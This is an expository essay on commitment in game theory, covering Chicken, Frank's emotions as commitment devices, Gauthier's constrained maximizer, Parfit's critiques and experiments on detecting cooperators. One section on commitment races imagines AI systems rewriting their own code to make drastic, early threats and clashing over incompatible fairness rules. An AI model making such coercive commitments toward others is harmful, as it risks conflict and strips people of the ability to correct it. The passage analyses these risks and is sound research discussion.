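| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
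| Row goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Row pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Column sees this and has to choose between swerving for 2 and crashing for 1. Column swerves, and Row gets 4. Unconditional commitment, which earned only 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, succeeds here. Column could have done the same, so both drivers want to be first. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash and get 1 each.

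The cost of this opportunity can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose that each driver has one chance to throw out the wheel and must decide without knowing what the other will do. Anyone who keeps the wheel will see whether the other has thrown theirs out, and will swerve if so. Suppose also that two drivers who both keep their wheels will both swerve, perhaps out of politeness. If the other driver commits with probability p:

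- Committing is worth 1p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p.
- Waiting is worth 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p.

Committing is better whenever p is below one half. If both drivers are equally bold, each commits half the time in equilibrium. They then crash in a quarter of their meetings and get 2.5 on average, compared with 3 if neither could remove the steering wheel.

The drivers commit less often when a crash is worse. If a crash is worth −10 instead of 1, a driver gains by committing only when p is below 1/13. The drivers then crash about once in 169 meetings, and their average payoff is 2.92. Schelling had noticed that the danger of simultaneous commitment discourages people from committing. But the calculation assumes that each driver knows roughly how likely the other is to commit, and two strangers may not know this about each other.

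Schelling also considers two people who bargain by letter in a society where everyone treats a signed offer as absolutely binding. If both sign before the other's letter arrives, they are stuck with incompatible offers. Someone who is known to be out of reach of the post has an advantage, because no letter can stop them from signing.

With three or more players, the order of commitments becomes more complicated. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) works through an example in which one player can block another's threat by committing before everyone else. If that player has to commit last, a counter-threat comes too late to influence anyone, and the player would have to carry it out.

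### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalizes from Chicken to any group of agents who decide purely by expected consequences. Such agents ignore history, including whether someone created the present situation by bullying them. They therefore threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. They also give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect, so whoever commits first can control what the others do.

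The player who commits "first" is the one whose commitment the other takes into account, even if that commitment comes later in time. If Row can predict what Column will commit to, Row may have to adapt to it before Column has done anything.

An agent that keeps learning about the others before it commits may discover that they have already committed, and its best response is then to give way. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has learned much, when it is least able to tell a good commitment from a disastrous one. Each gains by cutting its own thinking short, even though they would all do better if they all thought for longer.

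Even a commitment to resist bullying can lead to disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but have slightly different ideas of fairness. Suppose they have ten units to divide, and A can use all ten but B can use only five. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, their demands add up to 11.67 and each regards the other as a bully. Both rules are respectable, and either would have avoided the conflict if both agents had chosen it.

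Kokotajlo worries about AI in particular because a system that could rewrite its own code might easily make and prove drastic commitments. People mostly can't do this. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks how badly that could have gone if she could have committed to it. He wasn't certain at first that commitment races would be a big problem, but a year later he added that he considered them one of the most important things to think about.

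### How agents might avoid the race

Kokotajlo argues that an agent's intelligence may not protect it from making dangerous commitments, because it is under pressure to commit before it is intelligent enough to see the danger and choose more sensibly. A very capable agent might still be bound by commitments it made when it was less capable.

Another suggestion is to avoid finding out what the other side has done. Schelling noted that a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if nobody is there to receive the demand, and a driver in Chicken can likewise defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold. But putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to drive without looking, and two blindfolded drivers may crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, similarly argued that an agent could resist being influenced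 by another's commitments by refusing to simulate the other agent until it had made its own commitments. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but he still thought his proposal might keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

A more promising defence is to remove the gain from bullying. Suppose B thinks that A's fair share is 5 and A demands 6.67. B can accept with a probability slightly below 3/4 and otherwise reject the deal. A then expects slightly less than 5 from the demand and would have done better to ask for 5. B doesn't need to commit before A does, because the same rule makes any larger demand worse for A than asking for 5. If A honestly believes that 6.67 is fair, the deal fails about a quarter of the time instead of always.

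The weakness of the defence is that B's rule depends on B's idea of fairness. A could adopt a rule that punished B for insisting on 5 and justify it in the same way. The defence also deters only agents who adjust their demands to what will be accepted, which an agent already committed to demanding 6.67 can't do.

Agents could also agree to a waiting period, during which everyone announces their commitments and can still withdraw them after seeing the others'. This might prevent many accidents, but only among agents who have accepted the procedure, and it could start a new race over what to announce.

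Other researchers have looked for ways to limit the damage when commitments clash. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how agents interact that leave everyone at least as well off, however the original conflict would have gone. For example, the drivers in Chicken might install a barrier that gently stops both cars if neither swerves. With a fine for each driver, that outcome would be worth 1 instead of −10.

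The barrier can leave the drivers worse off. In the earlier calculation, if they respond to it by committing more boldly, p rises from 1/13 to 1/2 and their average payoff falls from 2.92 to 2.5. The barrier is sure to help only if they keep behaving as though the crash would be real.

### Emotions as commitment devices

People don't usually commit themselves by removing their own options, and most of the promises they keep have no contract behind them. The economist Robert Frank argues in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions often make such commitments credible. In one of his examples, Smith could steal Jones's $200 briefcase, and taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can steal the briefcase safely. If he knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and Jones keeps the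 briefcase without losing any earnings.

Guilt makes promises credible, just as anger makes threats credible. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a partner can be trusted when nobody is watching, and so gets offers that a purely calculating person doesn't. Frank argues that the feeling brings this advantage only if it is real. A person who is honest only out of self-interest will cheat when cheating serves them better, and other people know this.

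Others must also be able to recognize the feeling. Frank thinks they often can, because blushing, tone of voice and some facial expressions are hard to control. Experiments in which strangers predict each other's choices give this view some support. But if honest people do well because they look honest, we would expect dishonest people to evolve or learn the same look.

Frank answers with a model of a population that contains both types. With the payoffs used here, suppose a cooperator can give up 0.5 to examine possible partners and find another cooperator. A cooperator who does so gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. One who takes whatever partner comes along gets 1 + 2h on average, where h is the proportion of cooperators in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile as long as h is below three quarters.

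When h is below that level, cooperators check and get 2.5, while defectors interact only with one another and get 2, so cooperators become more common. When h is above it, nobody checks, so defectors get 2 + 2h, 1 more than cooperators, and become more common. The population settles at about three quarters cooperators. This result requires that reading honest signals take fairly little from a cooperator's payoff. If checking reduces the payoff by 1, cooperators who check get only 2, the same as the defectors.

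The theory is better at explaining why people might have such emotions than at showing how to acquire them. Nobody can decide on the spot to be capable of guilt, though Frank thinks upbringing and practice make a difference. Emotions can also commit people to the wrong thing. The unwillingness to back down that lets Jones keep his briefcase may also make two drivers with violent tempers crash in Chicken.

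Guilt's effect on the game is also unclear. It might lower the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and so turn the game into a stag hunt. Or a person might keep an agreement while still preferring the payoff of 4 for exploiting the other player. Frank's theory can allow for both, since a partner only needs to predict what the person will do.

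## Gauthier's constrained maximizer

David Gauthier developed a theory about people who keep their agreements while still wanting the payoff of 4. They may not care about the other player, and they keep the agreement because agents with this disposition do better.

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) was answering Thomas Hobbes's Foole, a character who grants that it can be rational to make an agreement but asks why he should keep it when breaking it would benefit him. If Gauthier has a good answer, part of morality follows from rational choice. He thought a perfectly competitive market would not need morality, because people who each pursue their own interests there reach a result that cannot be improved for everyone at once. Real markets often fall short of this, and he thought people then need to constrain themselves.

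### How a constrained maximizer chooses

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what it expects, when it acts, to be best for itself, so it defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximizer* is willing to do its part in a *joint strategy*, a plan that assigns an act to each player. Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that this is the plan the players would have agreed on if they had bargained rationally and could have bound themselves to the result. They may have made a real agreement, or they may have to work out separately what they would have agreed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan is for both to cooperate.

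A constrained maximizer cooperates only with players it thinks are likely enough to cooperate too. Suppose Row has this disposition and thinks that Column will cooperate with probability c. Row compares the expected value of cooperating, 1 + 2c, with the 2 that each player would get if neither cooperated, and so cooperates if c is more than one half.

Row can see as well as any straightforward maximizer that defecting would be worth 1 more, but doesn't act on it.

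### Deriving the condition

Someone choosing between the two dispositions might argue for straightforward maximization as follows. Other people will cooperate with some probability. When they do, a straightforward maximizer gets 4 and a constrained maximizer gets 3. When they don't, either type defects and gets 2. So it is better to be a straightforward maximizer.

Gauthier rejected this argument because it treats the probability as the same for both dispositions. If people are transparent, constrained maximizers can recognize straightforward maximizers and will defect against them. A straightforward maximizer then gets 2 from every meeting, while constrained maximizers get 3 when they meet each other.

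Real people are at best translucent, so the calculation has to include mistakes. For convenience, we can rescale the payoffs by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3, so that the exploited player gets 0, mutual defection gives each player 1/3, mutual cooperation gives each 2/3, and exploiting a cooperator gives 1. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and q the probability that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one when they meet.

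Both types start from the 1/3 that they would get if nobody ever cooperated.

- A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 by cooperating with another, which happens with probability rp. It loses 1/3 to an exploiter with probability (1 − r)q. It therefore expects 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.
- A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 by exploiting a constrained one, which happens with probability rq. It therefore expects 1/3 + 2rq/3.

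Being a constrained maximizer pays when rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Collecting the terms in q gives rp > (1 + r)q, or:

p/q > (r + 1)/r

| Proportion of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must be more than |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 |
| 1/4 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2.33 |
| 9/10 | 2.11 |

In an evenly divided population, recognition must therefore be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.2, constrained maximizers get 2.25 on the original scale, slightly more than the 2.2 that straightforward maximizers get. If only a quarter of the population are constrained maximizers, they get 2.025 with the same p and q, and straightforward maximizers get 2.1. However many constrained maximizers there are, the ratio of p to q must be more than 2, because exploiting one of them gains twice as much as cooperating with one.

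These thresholds depend on the payoffs. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 10 instead of 4, p/q would have to be more than 9 in an evenly divided population.

The calculation leaves out the case in which one constrained maximizer cooperates while another misreads it and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model. With the payoffs used here, the addition does not change the condition, provided that p now stands for the probability that one constrained maximizer cooperates with another, whether or not the other does the same. Cooperating lowers one's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so two constrained maximizers each expect 2 − p + 2p = 2 + p.

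Gauthier had earlier argued that constrained maximizers must do better because they have some chance of cooperating and straightforward maximizers have none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that this chance has to be large enough to make up for the times when others exploit them. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier makes a more limited claim. He accepts that constrained maximization would not be advantageous in a world of Fooles, and Sugden notes that Gauthier relies on informal judgements about how readable people are and how many of them are already constrained maximizers.

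### Can anyone choose a disposition?

Gauthier imagines a rational person choosing between the two dispositions while taking everyone else's as fixed. He calls this imagined choice a "heuristic device" for expressing his view that the rational disposition is the one that maximizes the agent's utility. So his theory doesn't require that anyone ever made the choice.

This protects him from the complaint that people can't change their characters overnight, but it also makes the theory less useful to a straightforward maximizer who wants to escape the dilemma. Such a person learns that another disposition would be better but not how to acquire it. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* criticizes Gauthier for never specifying a mechanism.

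Some evidence suggests that dispositions respond to training, though not always in the direction Gauthier would want. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) concluded that learning the self-interest model used in economics is partly responsible for making people behave more selfishly, although it is hard to separate its effects from differences between the people who sign up for the training. If a few terms of economics can make people less cooperative, some other education could presumably make them more cooperative. But a gradual change in how often people cooperate is much less than a settled disposition to cooperate with trustworthy partners even when the temptation to defect is large.

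The disposition also has to hold after it has led the partner to cooperate. At that point, a constrained maximizer can still gain 1 by defecting, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to forgo that gain.

### How well people read each other

Frank, Gilovich and Regan also tested whether people can predict who will cooperate, in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put 99 students in groups of three strangers. The students talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they were about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each then played the other two and predicted what they would do. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, spaced like the payoffs used here. Students who planned to defect had a reason to hide it, but the predictions were still better than chance.

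In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies and combined the results with those of the original study and of replications by Jeannette Brosig and by Lawrence Reed and colleagues. They measured accuracy with an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. A value of 1 means predictions are no better than chance.

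| Study | Players | Predictions | Conversation before the game | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes in pairs | 2.58 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes in threes or fours | 0.90 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes in threes | 2.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes in pairs or threes | 4.00 |

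Across all six studies the odds ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. The results varied a good deal between studies. Players tended to predict cooperation too often.

So people are translucent in Gauthier's sense, since they can read one another better than chance. His formula can be used to check whether they are translucent enough. If players predict cooperation from 80% of the people who go on to cooperate, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they also predict it from about 65% of those who go on to defect. If they cooperated whenever they predicted cooperation, p would be 0.8 and q would be 0.65, so p/q would be about 1.2. Constrained maximization needs p/q to be above 2 even when nearly everyone has adopted it. The odds ratio of 4 in the third study would reduce q to 0.5, but p/q would still be only 1.6. The odds ratio would have to be above 11 for constrained maximizers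 to do better in an evenly divided population with p at 0.8.

Players could cooperate only with people they felt sure about. But p/q is always smaller than the odds ratio, so this helps only if their confident predictions are also much more accurate. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that players were more confident when they were right.

These figures are only a rough guide. The analysis left out players who openly promised to defect, and their partners all predicted it correctly. Some cooperators may have cooperated only because they liked their partners, which would not make them constrained maximizers. People also usually know their friends and colleagues for much longer than half an hour. In Brosig's data, the few players who already knew each other made no mistakes, but acquaintances in the first of the three new studies were right only 70% of the time, when guessing would have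 given 74.5%.

Strangers are worse at predicting each other's choices when they aren't expecting a game. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them about the Prisoner's Dilemma. About two thirds of the choices were cooperative. The students guessed 109 of 206 choices correctly, compared with 108 expected by chance. They had mostly assumed that others would choose as they did, since 87% of their guesses matched their own choices. People who watched the conversations on video did little or no better.

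Binmore calls this approach the "transparent disposition fallacy". In his view, it assumes that people have the willpower to commit themselves to a way of playing and that others can read their faces well enough to know it. He points out that if this were true, nobody could play poker. Gauthier can reply that his argument requires only translucency. This answers the objection in principle, but the experiments suggest that people would have to be much more translucent than strangers are to each other.

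### Only seeming trustworthy

A straightforward maximizer who can pass for a constrained one benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating in return. Constrained maximizers would cooperate with the impostor as often as with one another, so the impostor would expect 2 + 2rp, while a genuine constrained maximizer expects at most 2 + rp.

Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, observe that people have reason both to find partners who will cooperate and to persuade others that they will cooperate themselves. Better detection therefore makes a better disguise more valuable. Manson and colleagues mention that this arms race could leave cooperation common and exploitation rare but persistent. Their own experiment gives some reason to worry about charm, because guessers were more likely to expect cooperation from people with more psychopathic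 traits, such as callousness and manipulativeness, after the analysis accounted for the guessers' own choices.

Keeping up a disguise takes effort, though, and the disguise may fail just when it is needed. If the effort reduces the impostor's payoff by 0.5 per meeting, and everyone else is a constrained maximizer with p at 0.8, the impostor expects 2 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 3.1 and a genuine constrained maximizer expects 2.8. The effort would have to reduce the payoff by more than 0.8 for honesty to be the better policy. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on most people finding it much easier to look trustworthy by being trustworthy than by pretending. This seems plausible among people who live and work together for years, but much less so among strangers.

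*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* describes a maximizer who, without faking anything, cooperates with cooperators and defects only when this won't make others less likely to cooperate in future. This maximizer does better than a constrained maximizer by defecting when nobody can find out. People who judge each other by past conduct can't tell the two apart, and Gauthier's argument therefore requires that people can detect the disposition itself.

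### "I cooperate if you do"

Even if two constrained maximizers meet and recognise each other with certainty, it isn't obvious that they will cooperate. Row is disposed to cooperate if Column will, and Column is disposed to cooperate if Row will. The philosopher Richmond Campbell asked, "But how are we any closer to a decision?" (quoted in Sobel 1991, *Constrained Maximization*). Holly Smith raised a similar objection.

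Both cooperate if each expects the other to, but if each expects the other to defect, c is 0, doing one's part is worth 1 instead of 2, and both defect. Either result is consistent with both dispositions. This is a serious problem for the calculation, because p is supposed to be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other *and cooperate*, and so far nothing guarantees that they will cooperate once they recognise each other.

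One way to break the circle is to make the disposition respond to the other player's disposition instead of their act. Row would then cooperate with any constrained maximizer. But if a constrained maximizer is someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers, the definition refers to itself, and Row can't tell whom it covers. J. V. Howard showed in 1988 that a computer program can get round this by checking whether its opponent's text is identical to its own. Two people have no text to compare, and the test would reject a perfectly good cooperator who was written slightly differently. (Programs can also use Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to cooperate with others that are not exact copies.)

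Sugden's reading of Gauthier suggests another reply. Sugden imagines two footballers in a version of the High and Low game that Sobel's players couldn't solve. They are slightly more likely to score if both go right than if both go left, and can't score if they split up. Their coach tells them both to go right, and one of them objects that the coach hasn't given either player a reason to go right. Sugden thinks the two are at cross-purposes, because the player is asking what *he* should do, given what he expects of his teammate, while the coach is telling them what *they* should do together.

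Two constrained maximizers who have recognised each other are in much the same position as the footballers, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable but cooperation is better for both. If they ask the coach's question, the answer is to cooperate. This is a small addition to the theory, because constrained maximizers already think in terms of joint strategies, but it brings back the joint reasoning that Sobel refused to allow his hyper-rational players. Gauthier didn't want to use such reasoning for coordination games. He thought ordinary maximizers could solve those by choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but Sugden argues that individual maximizing can't justify that principle.

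### The reciprocal cooperator

The philosopher Peter Danielson accepted much of Gauthier's approach but thought that another disposition did better than constrained maximization. Constrained maximizers cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate, including people who would cooperate whatever happened. Danielson's *reciprocal cooperator* defects against these unconditional cooperators and takes the 4. It cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on its own.

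The reciprocal cooperator has to cooperate with a constrained maximizer, so both get 3. It defects against a straightforward maximizer and gets 2, as a constrained maximizer would. It does better only against unconditional cooperators, from whom it gets 4 instead of 3. If unconditional cooperators make up a tenth of the population, it averages 0.1 more per meeting than a constrained maximizer.

The reciprocal cooperator needs more information, since it must know what its partner would do in a situation that may never arise. If it mistakes a constrained maximizer for an unconditional cooperator, it may lose a partner whose cooperation would have earned it 3. Its advantage also depends on meeting unconditional cooperators, who do badly and may learn to be more careful.

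These replies limit the gain but don't restore Gauthier's conclusion. He wanted to show that the disposition that benefits its holder most is also a moral one, but the reciprocal cooperator takes advantage of the most trusting people, which no one would call moral. He can't exclude it for being unfair, because his argument judges dispositions by how well they serve the people who have them. At most, he can hope that others will notice how it exploits trusting people and refuse to deal with it.

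### Where constrained maximizers get stuck

Sobel doubted that constrained maximizers would cooperate in every Prisoner's Dilemma. They might fail to in what Sobel calls "stretched" dilemmas, where the players would do better to draw lots for the role of exploiter than to cooperate. Suppose the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 7 instead of 4. Tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom then gives each player an expected payoff of (7 + 1)/2 = 4, while mutual cooperation gives each only 3. If constrained maximizers insist on something close to the ideal bargain and have no coin that both can see, they may reject mutual cooperation and end up with 2 each. In correspondence with Sobel, Gauthier agreed that lacking a shared lottery shouldn't stop players from cooperating when cooperation would still benefit both. Sobel sketched changes to the rule that would help but warned that they had drawbacks.

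In other games, he thinks that constrained maximizers may be unable to decide what to do. Suppose Row and Column each choose one of two options. Row gets 4 and Column 3 if both choose the first, Row gets 3 and Column 4 if both choose the second, and both get nothing if their choices differ. If each has a 4/7 chance of choosing their own favourite, they match less than half the time and each expects 12/7, or about 1.7. Using a shared coin toss to pick the option would give each an expected 3.5. But each is willing to follow a joint plan only if the other will follow the same one, and being transparent can make this worse, because each sees only that the other is waiting too. Letting them talk and make explicit agreements would help, but it would also make constrained maximization depend more on actual agreements than Gauthier intended.

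Sobel found a further difficulty in games with more than two players. Gauthier said that constrained maximizers must exclude straightforward maximizers from the benefits of cooperation, or there would be no benefits to share. Sobel constructed a three-person dilemma as a counterexample. Row and Column are constrained maximizers and get 3 each by cooperating, although the third player, Level, defects. If everyone defected, they would get 2 each. If Row defected as well as Level, Column would get only 1 by cooperating, so Column would defect too and Row would get 2. Row and Column therefore do better as constrained maximizers, while Level does better as a straightforward maximizer who benefits from their cooperation. Sobel (1996) adds that nothing in Gauthier's official definition tells constrained maximizers to exclude Level. In such a group, the best disposition for a player depends on the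 dispositions the others already have.

### When the others are choosing too

Gauthier's chooser takes everyone else's disposition as fixed. Franssen argues that Gauthier's argument therefore applies only to a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are rational choosers too, r depends on what they decide, and they face the same choice, so no one can take r as given.

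Take two people who choose their dispositions before they meet, with p at 0.7 and q at 0.2 as before. On the original scale, their expected payoffs are:

| | Column constrained | Column straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Row constrained | 2.7, 2.7 | 1.8, 2.4 |
| Row straightforward | 2.4, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt. Row should become a constrained maximizer if and only if the chance that Column will do so is more than 0.4. If both players are constrained maximizers, or both are straightforward maximizers, neither has a reason to change. Franssen concludes that both players will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. One of them, according to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, is that everyone knows how good everyone else is at detecting dispositions, and knows that the others know it.

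Even the stag hunt depends on fairly good detection. With the figures calculated from the experiments (p = 0.8 and q = 0.65), two constrained maximizers would get 2.8 each, and two straightforward maximizers would get 2 each. If a straightforward maximizer met a constrained one, the straightforward one would get 3.3 and the constrained one 1.35. The choice between dispositions is then itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each person does better with straightforward maximization whatever the other chooses, but both do better if both choose constraint than if neither does.

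## Whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire

Once a constrained maximizer's partner is certain to cooperate, the disposition has already brought its benefit, and defecting would yield 4 instead of 3. Gauthier thinks it is still rational to cooperate, because he holds that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) restates Gauthier's claim as one about agreements, that under certain conditions it is rational to make an agreement and, if so, it is rational to keep it.

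Many critics grant, at least for the sake of argument, that being a constrained maximizer can benefit a person, but they deny that this makes the cooperative act rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to do something irrational, and he called this "rational irrationality". Causal decision theorists can say the same about someone who becomes disposed to take one box before meeting Newcomb's predictor.

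A constrained maximizer's partner won't care whether cooperating is rational, since the constrained maximizer cooperates either way. But if it is irrational to keep an agreement when breaking it would be more advantageous, then Hobbes's Foole is right, and constrained maximizers benefit from a disposition to act irrationally.

### Gauthier's case for keeping one's word

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, returns to Hume's two farmers and makes the example as difficult for his own view as he can. The farmer whose corn ripens first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. He will never see his neighbours again, doesn't care about them, and has no reputation to protect. With the payoffs used here, he gets 2 if both harvest alone, 3 if they help each other, and 4 if he accepts help and doesn't return it.

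The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer is a poor liar, so the farmer needs to give a sincere assurance that he will return the help. He would most like to give the assurance and then break it. Gauthier argues that the farmer can't plan this, because someone who gives a sincere assurance intends to keep it and believes that he will. He may change his mind later, but he can't plan to. The best plan he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, which gets him 3. According to Gauthier, this is his reason for helping when the time comes.

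Gauthier then considers an objector who agrees that the farmer has this reason but thinks the saving from not helping is a better one. If so, the farmer knows now that he won't help, so he can't give a sincere assurance and harvests alone for 2. The objector might reply that reasons change in strength, so the plan matters more today and the saving will matter more in two weeks. But the farmer can foresee that too, so he still can't give the assurance. To get the 3, he has to believe that the plan will still be the better reason after his own corn is in.

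Gauthier rejects the idea that a rational person has to settle for 2 here in the same way that a poor liar has to do without the profits of lying. A poor liar is limited in what he can do, whereas a rational person could perform any of the available acts and chooses among them for reasons. If choosing correctly can be expected to leave him worse off by his own standards, Gauthier thinks we have misunderstood what his reasons are.

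This is a good argument about what the farmer has to believe beforehand. He would clearly benefit from believing that he will have sufficient reason to help, but it is less clear that the belief would be true. Gauthier also makes the large concession that, because people deliberate at different times, no account of reasons can guarantee that those who act on them will always expect their lives to go as well as possible.

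### A threat over a coconut

A disposition can benefit an agent at one time and harm them at another, so the principle needs to specify when the disposition has to be beneficial. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit tests three versions of the principle on a case he calls Your Fatal Threat.

Two people live on a desert island and can read each other perfectly. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, who always does what he threatens to do. He hopes to make the other his slave. Her only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, because there is no point in threatening someone who never gives in, and she manages to become one. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If she refuses, both will die.

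Gauthier began with version (A), according to which it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. The woman reasonably believed this about her disposition, so version (A) implies that it is rational for her to refuse and be killed. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion.

He later moved to version (B), which requires that she can still reasonably believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. When she hears the threat, she learns that it didn't, so she can hand over the coconut. Parfit then supposes that she knows she would have died some time ago if she had not become a threat-ignorer, and that a rescue party has just landed, so she will soon be free if she survives. The disposition has benefited her overall, even though it is about to kill her, so version (B) implies that she should refuse.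 Parfit can see why people might feel bound by promises that have benefited them, but not why anyone should die out of loyalty to a habit of ignoring threats.

Version (C) requires that having the disposition makes her life go better *now*. She can then rationally hand over the coconut, but the Foole can also rationally break his promise. Being trustworthy benefited him while he was negotiating. Once the other side has done its part, and he can break his word quickly and in secret, he would be better off without the disposition, if only for a few minutes.

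| Version | When the disposition must pay | Is it rational to refuse the coconut? | Is it rational to keep a promise one could secretly break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | In prospect, when one acquires it | Yes | Yes |
| (B) | Over one's life as a whole | Yes, if it once saved her life | Yes, if being trustworthy has paid overall |
| (C) | At the time of acting | No | No |

Parfit reports that Gauthier came to describe these as levels of commitment, with (A) the strongest and (C) the weakest. Parfit admits that moving from (A) to (B) hardly weakens Gauthier's defence of morality, since most of the moral constraints Gauthier had in mind are not bad for people on the whole. So (B) is probably Gauthier's best position, though it means accepting that the woman should sometimes let herself be killed.

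Gauthier could try to avoid this by saying that the threat-ignorer chose too crude a disposition and should have made an exception for disasters. But he points out that a threat-ignorer who makes exceptions may be less well protected. Parfit adds that if the disposition to ignore threats can have exceptions, so can the disposition to keep promises, and Hobbes's Foole could then propose exceptions for promises he would benefit from breaking.

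Her disposition, however strong, doesn't show that she can't give up the coconut, since nothing else stops her. Parfit compares this with other cases in which people say that someone could have acted differently, meaning that the person would have done so if their desires had been different. The strength of her disposition may excuse her for refusing, but it doesn't make refusing rational.

### The man who takes the drug

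In a second example, which Parfit calls Schelling's Case, a disposition benefits the person while he is acting on it. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. Threats no longer work on him and he can't call the police, so the robber has good reason to leave.

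Parfit and Gauthier agree that it was rational for the man to take the drug. Under its influence, he burns his manuscripts *because* he wants to preserve them. Gauthier says that this is rational too, because it convinces the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore adds to the example that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing, but the disposition that leads the man to burn them is still protecting him as he acts. Even version (C) therefore implies that the burning is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

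Gauthier was willing to say that the case shows our ordinary ideas about rationality are mistaken. He also said that "rationality" was a technical term in his dispute with Parfit. Parfit replied that he was asking about rationality in the ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's view would be trivial if it were true only by stipulation.

Gauthier could give a better answer using his argument about the farmers. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help is carrying out a plan that he chose and still understands. The drugged man planned only to become immune to threats, and burning manuscripts was not part of that plan. A principle about carrying out plans therefore need not cover the burning. Gauthier would still have to explain why the farmer should carry out the part of his plan that no longer benefits him.

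### Using the self-interest theory to replace itself

In an early version of his argument, Gauthier started from the standard self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. He argued that people would do better if they accepted his view, on which an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent. By the standard theory, it would therefore be rational for them to adopt his view, and he concluded that his view was correct.

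The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out to Parfit that the standard theory's recommendation to believe Gauthier's view can't support that view. The two are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation carries no weight.

The change is also less necessary than Gauthier supposed. Someone who accepts the standard theory can agree that it is rational to acquire a beneficial disposition, because doing so has good effects. They can try to become trustworthy and expect to keep their promises afterwards. They differ from Gauthier only in thinking that it will be irrational to keep them.

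Gauthier later stopped relying on the standard theory and argued directly that it would be better for people to accept his view. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier had himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the rewards wouldn't make those beliefs true. Suppose the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. It might be sensible to acquire this belief, if one could, but it would still be false. If usefulness is all that supports Gauthier's view, the belief that it is rational to act morally may be only a useful illusion.

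Gauthier can distinguish his test of a theory of rationality from the demon's. As MacIntosh explains in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier holds that the correct theory is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. The demon pays people for believing a theory whether or not they act on it. Gauthier's test is more reasonable because a theory of practical rationality is supposed to guide action. But a critic can still say that the best theory to follow over a lifetime may be wrong about particular acts.

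### The toxin puzzle
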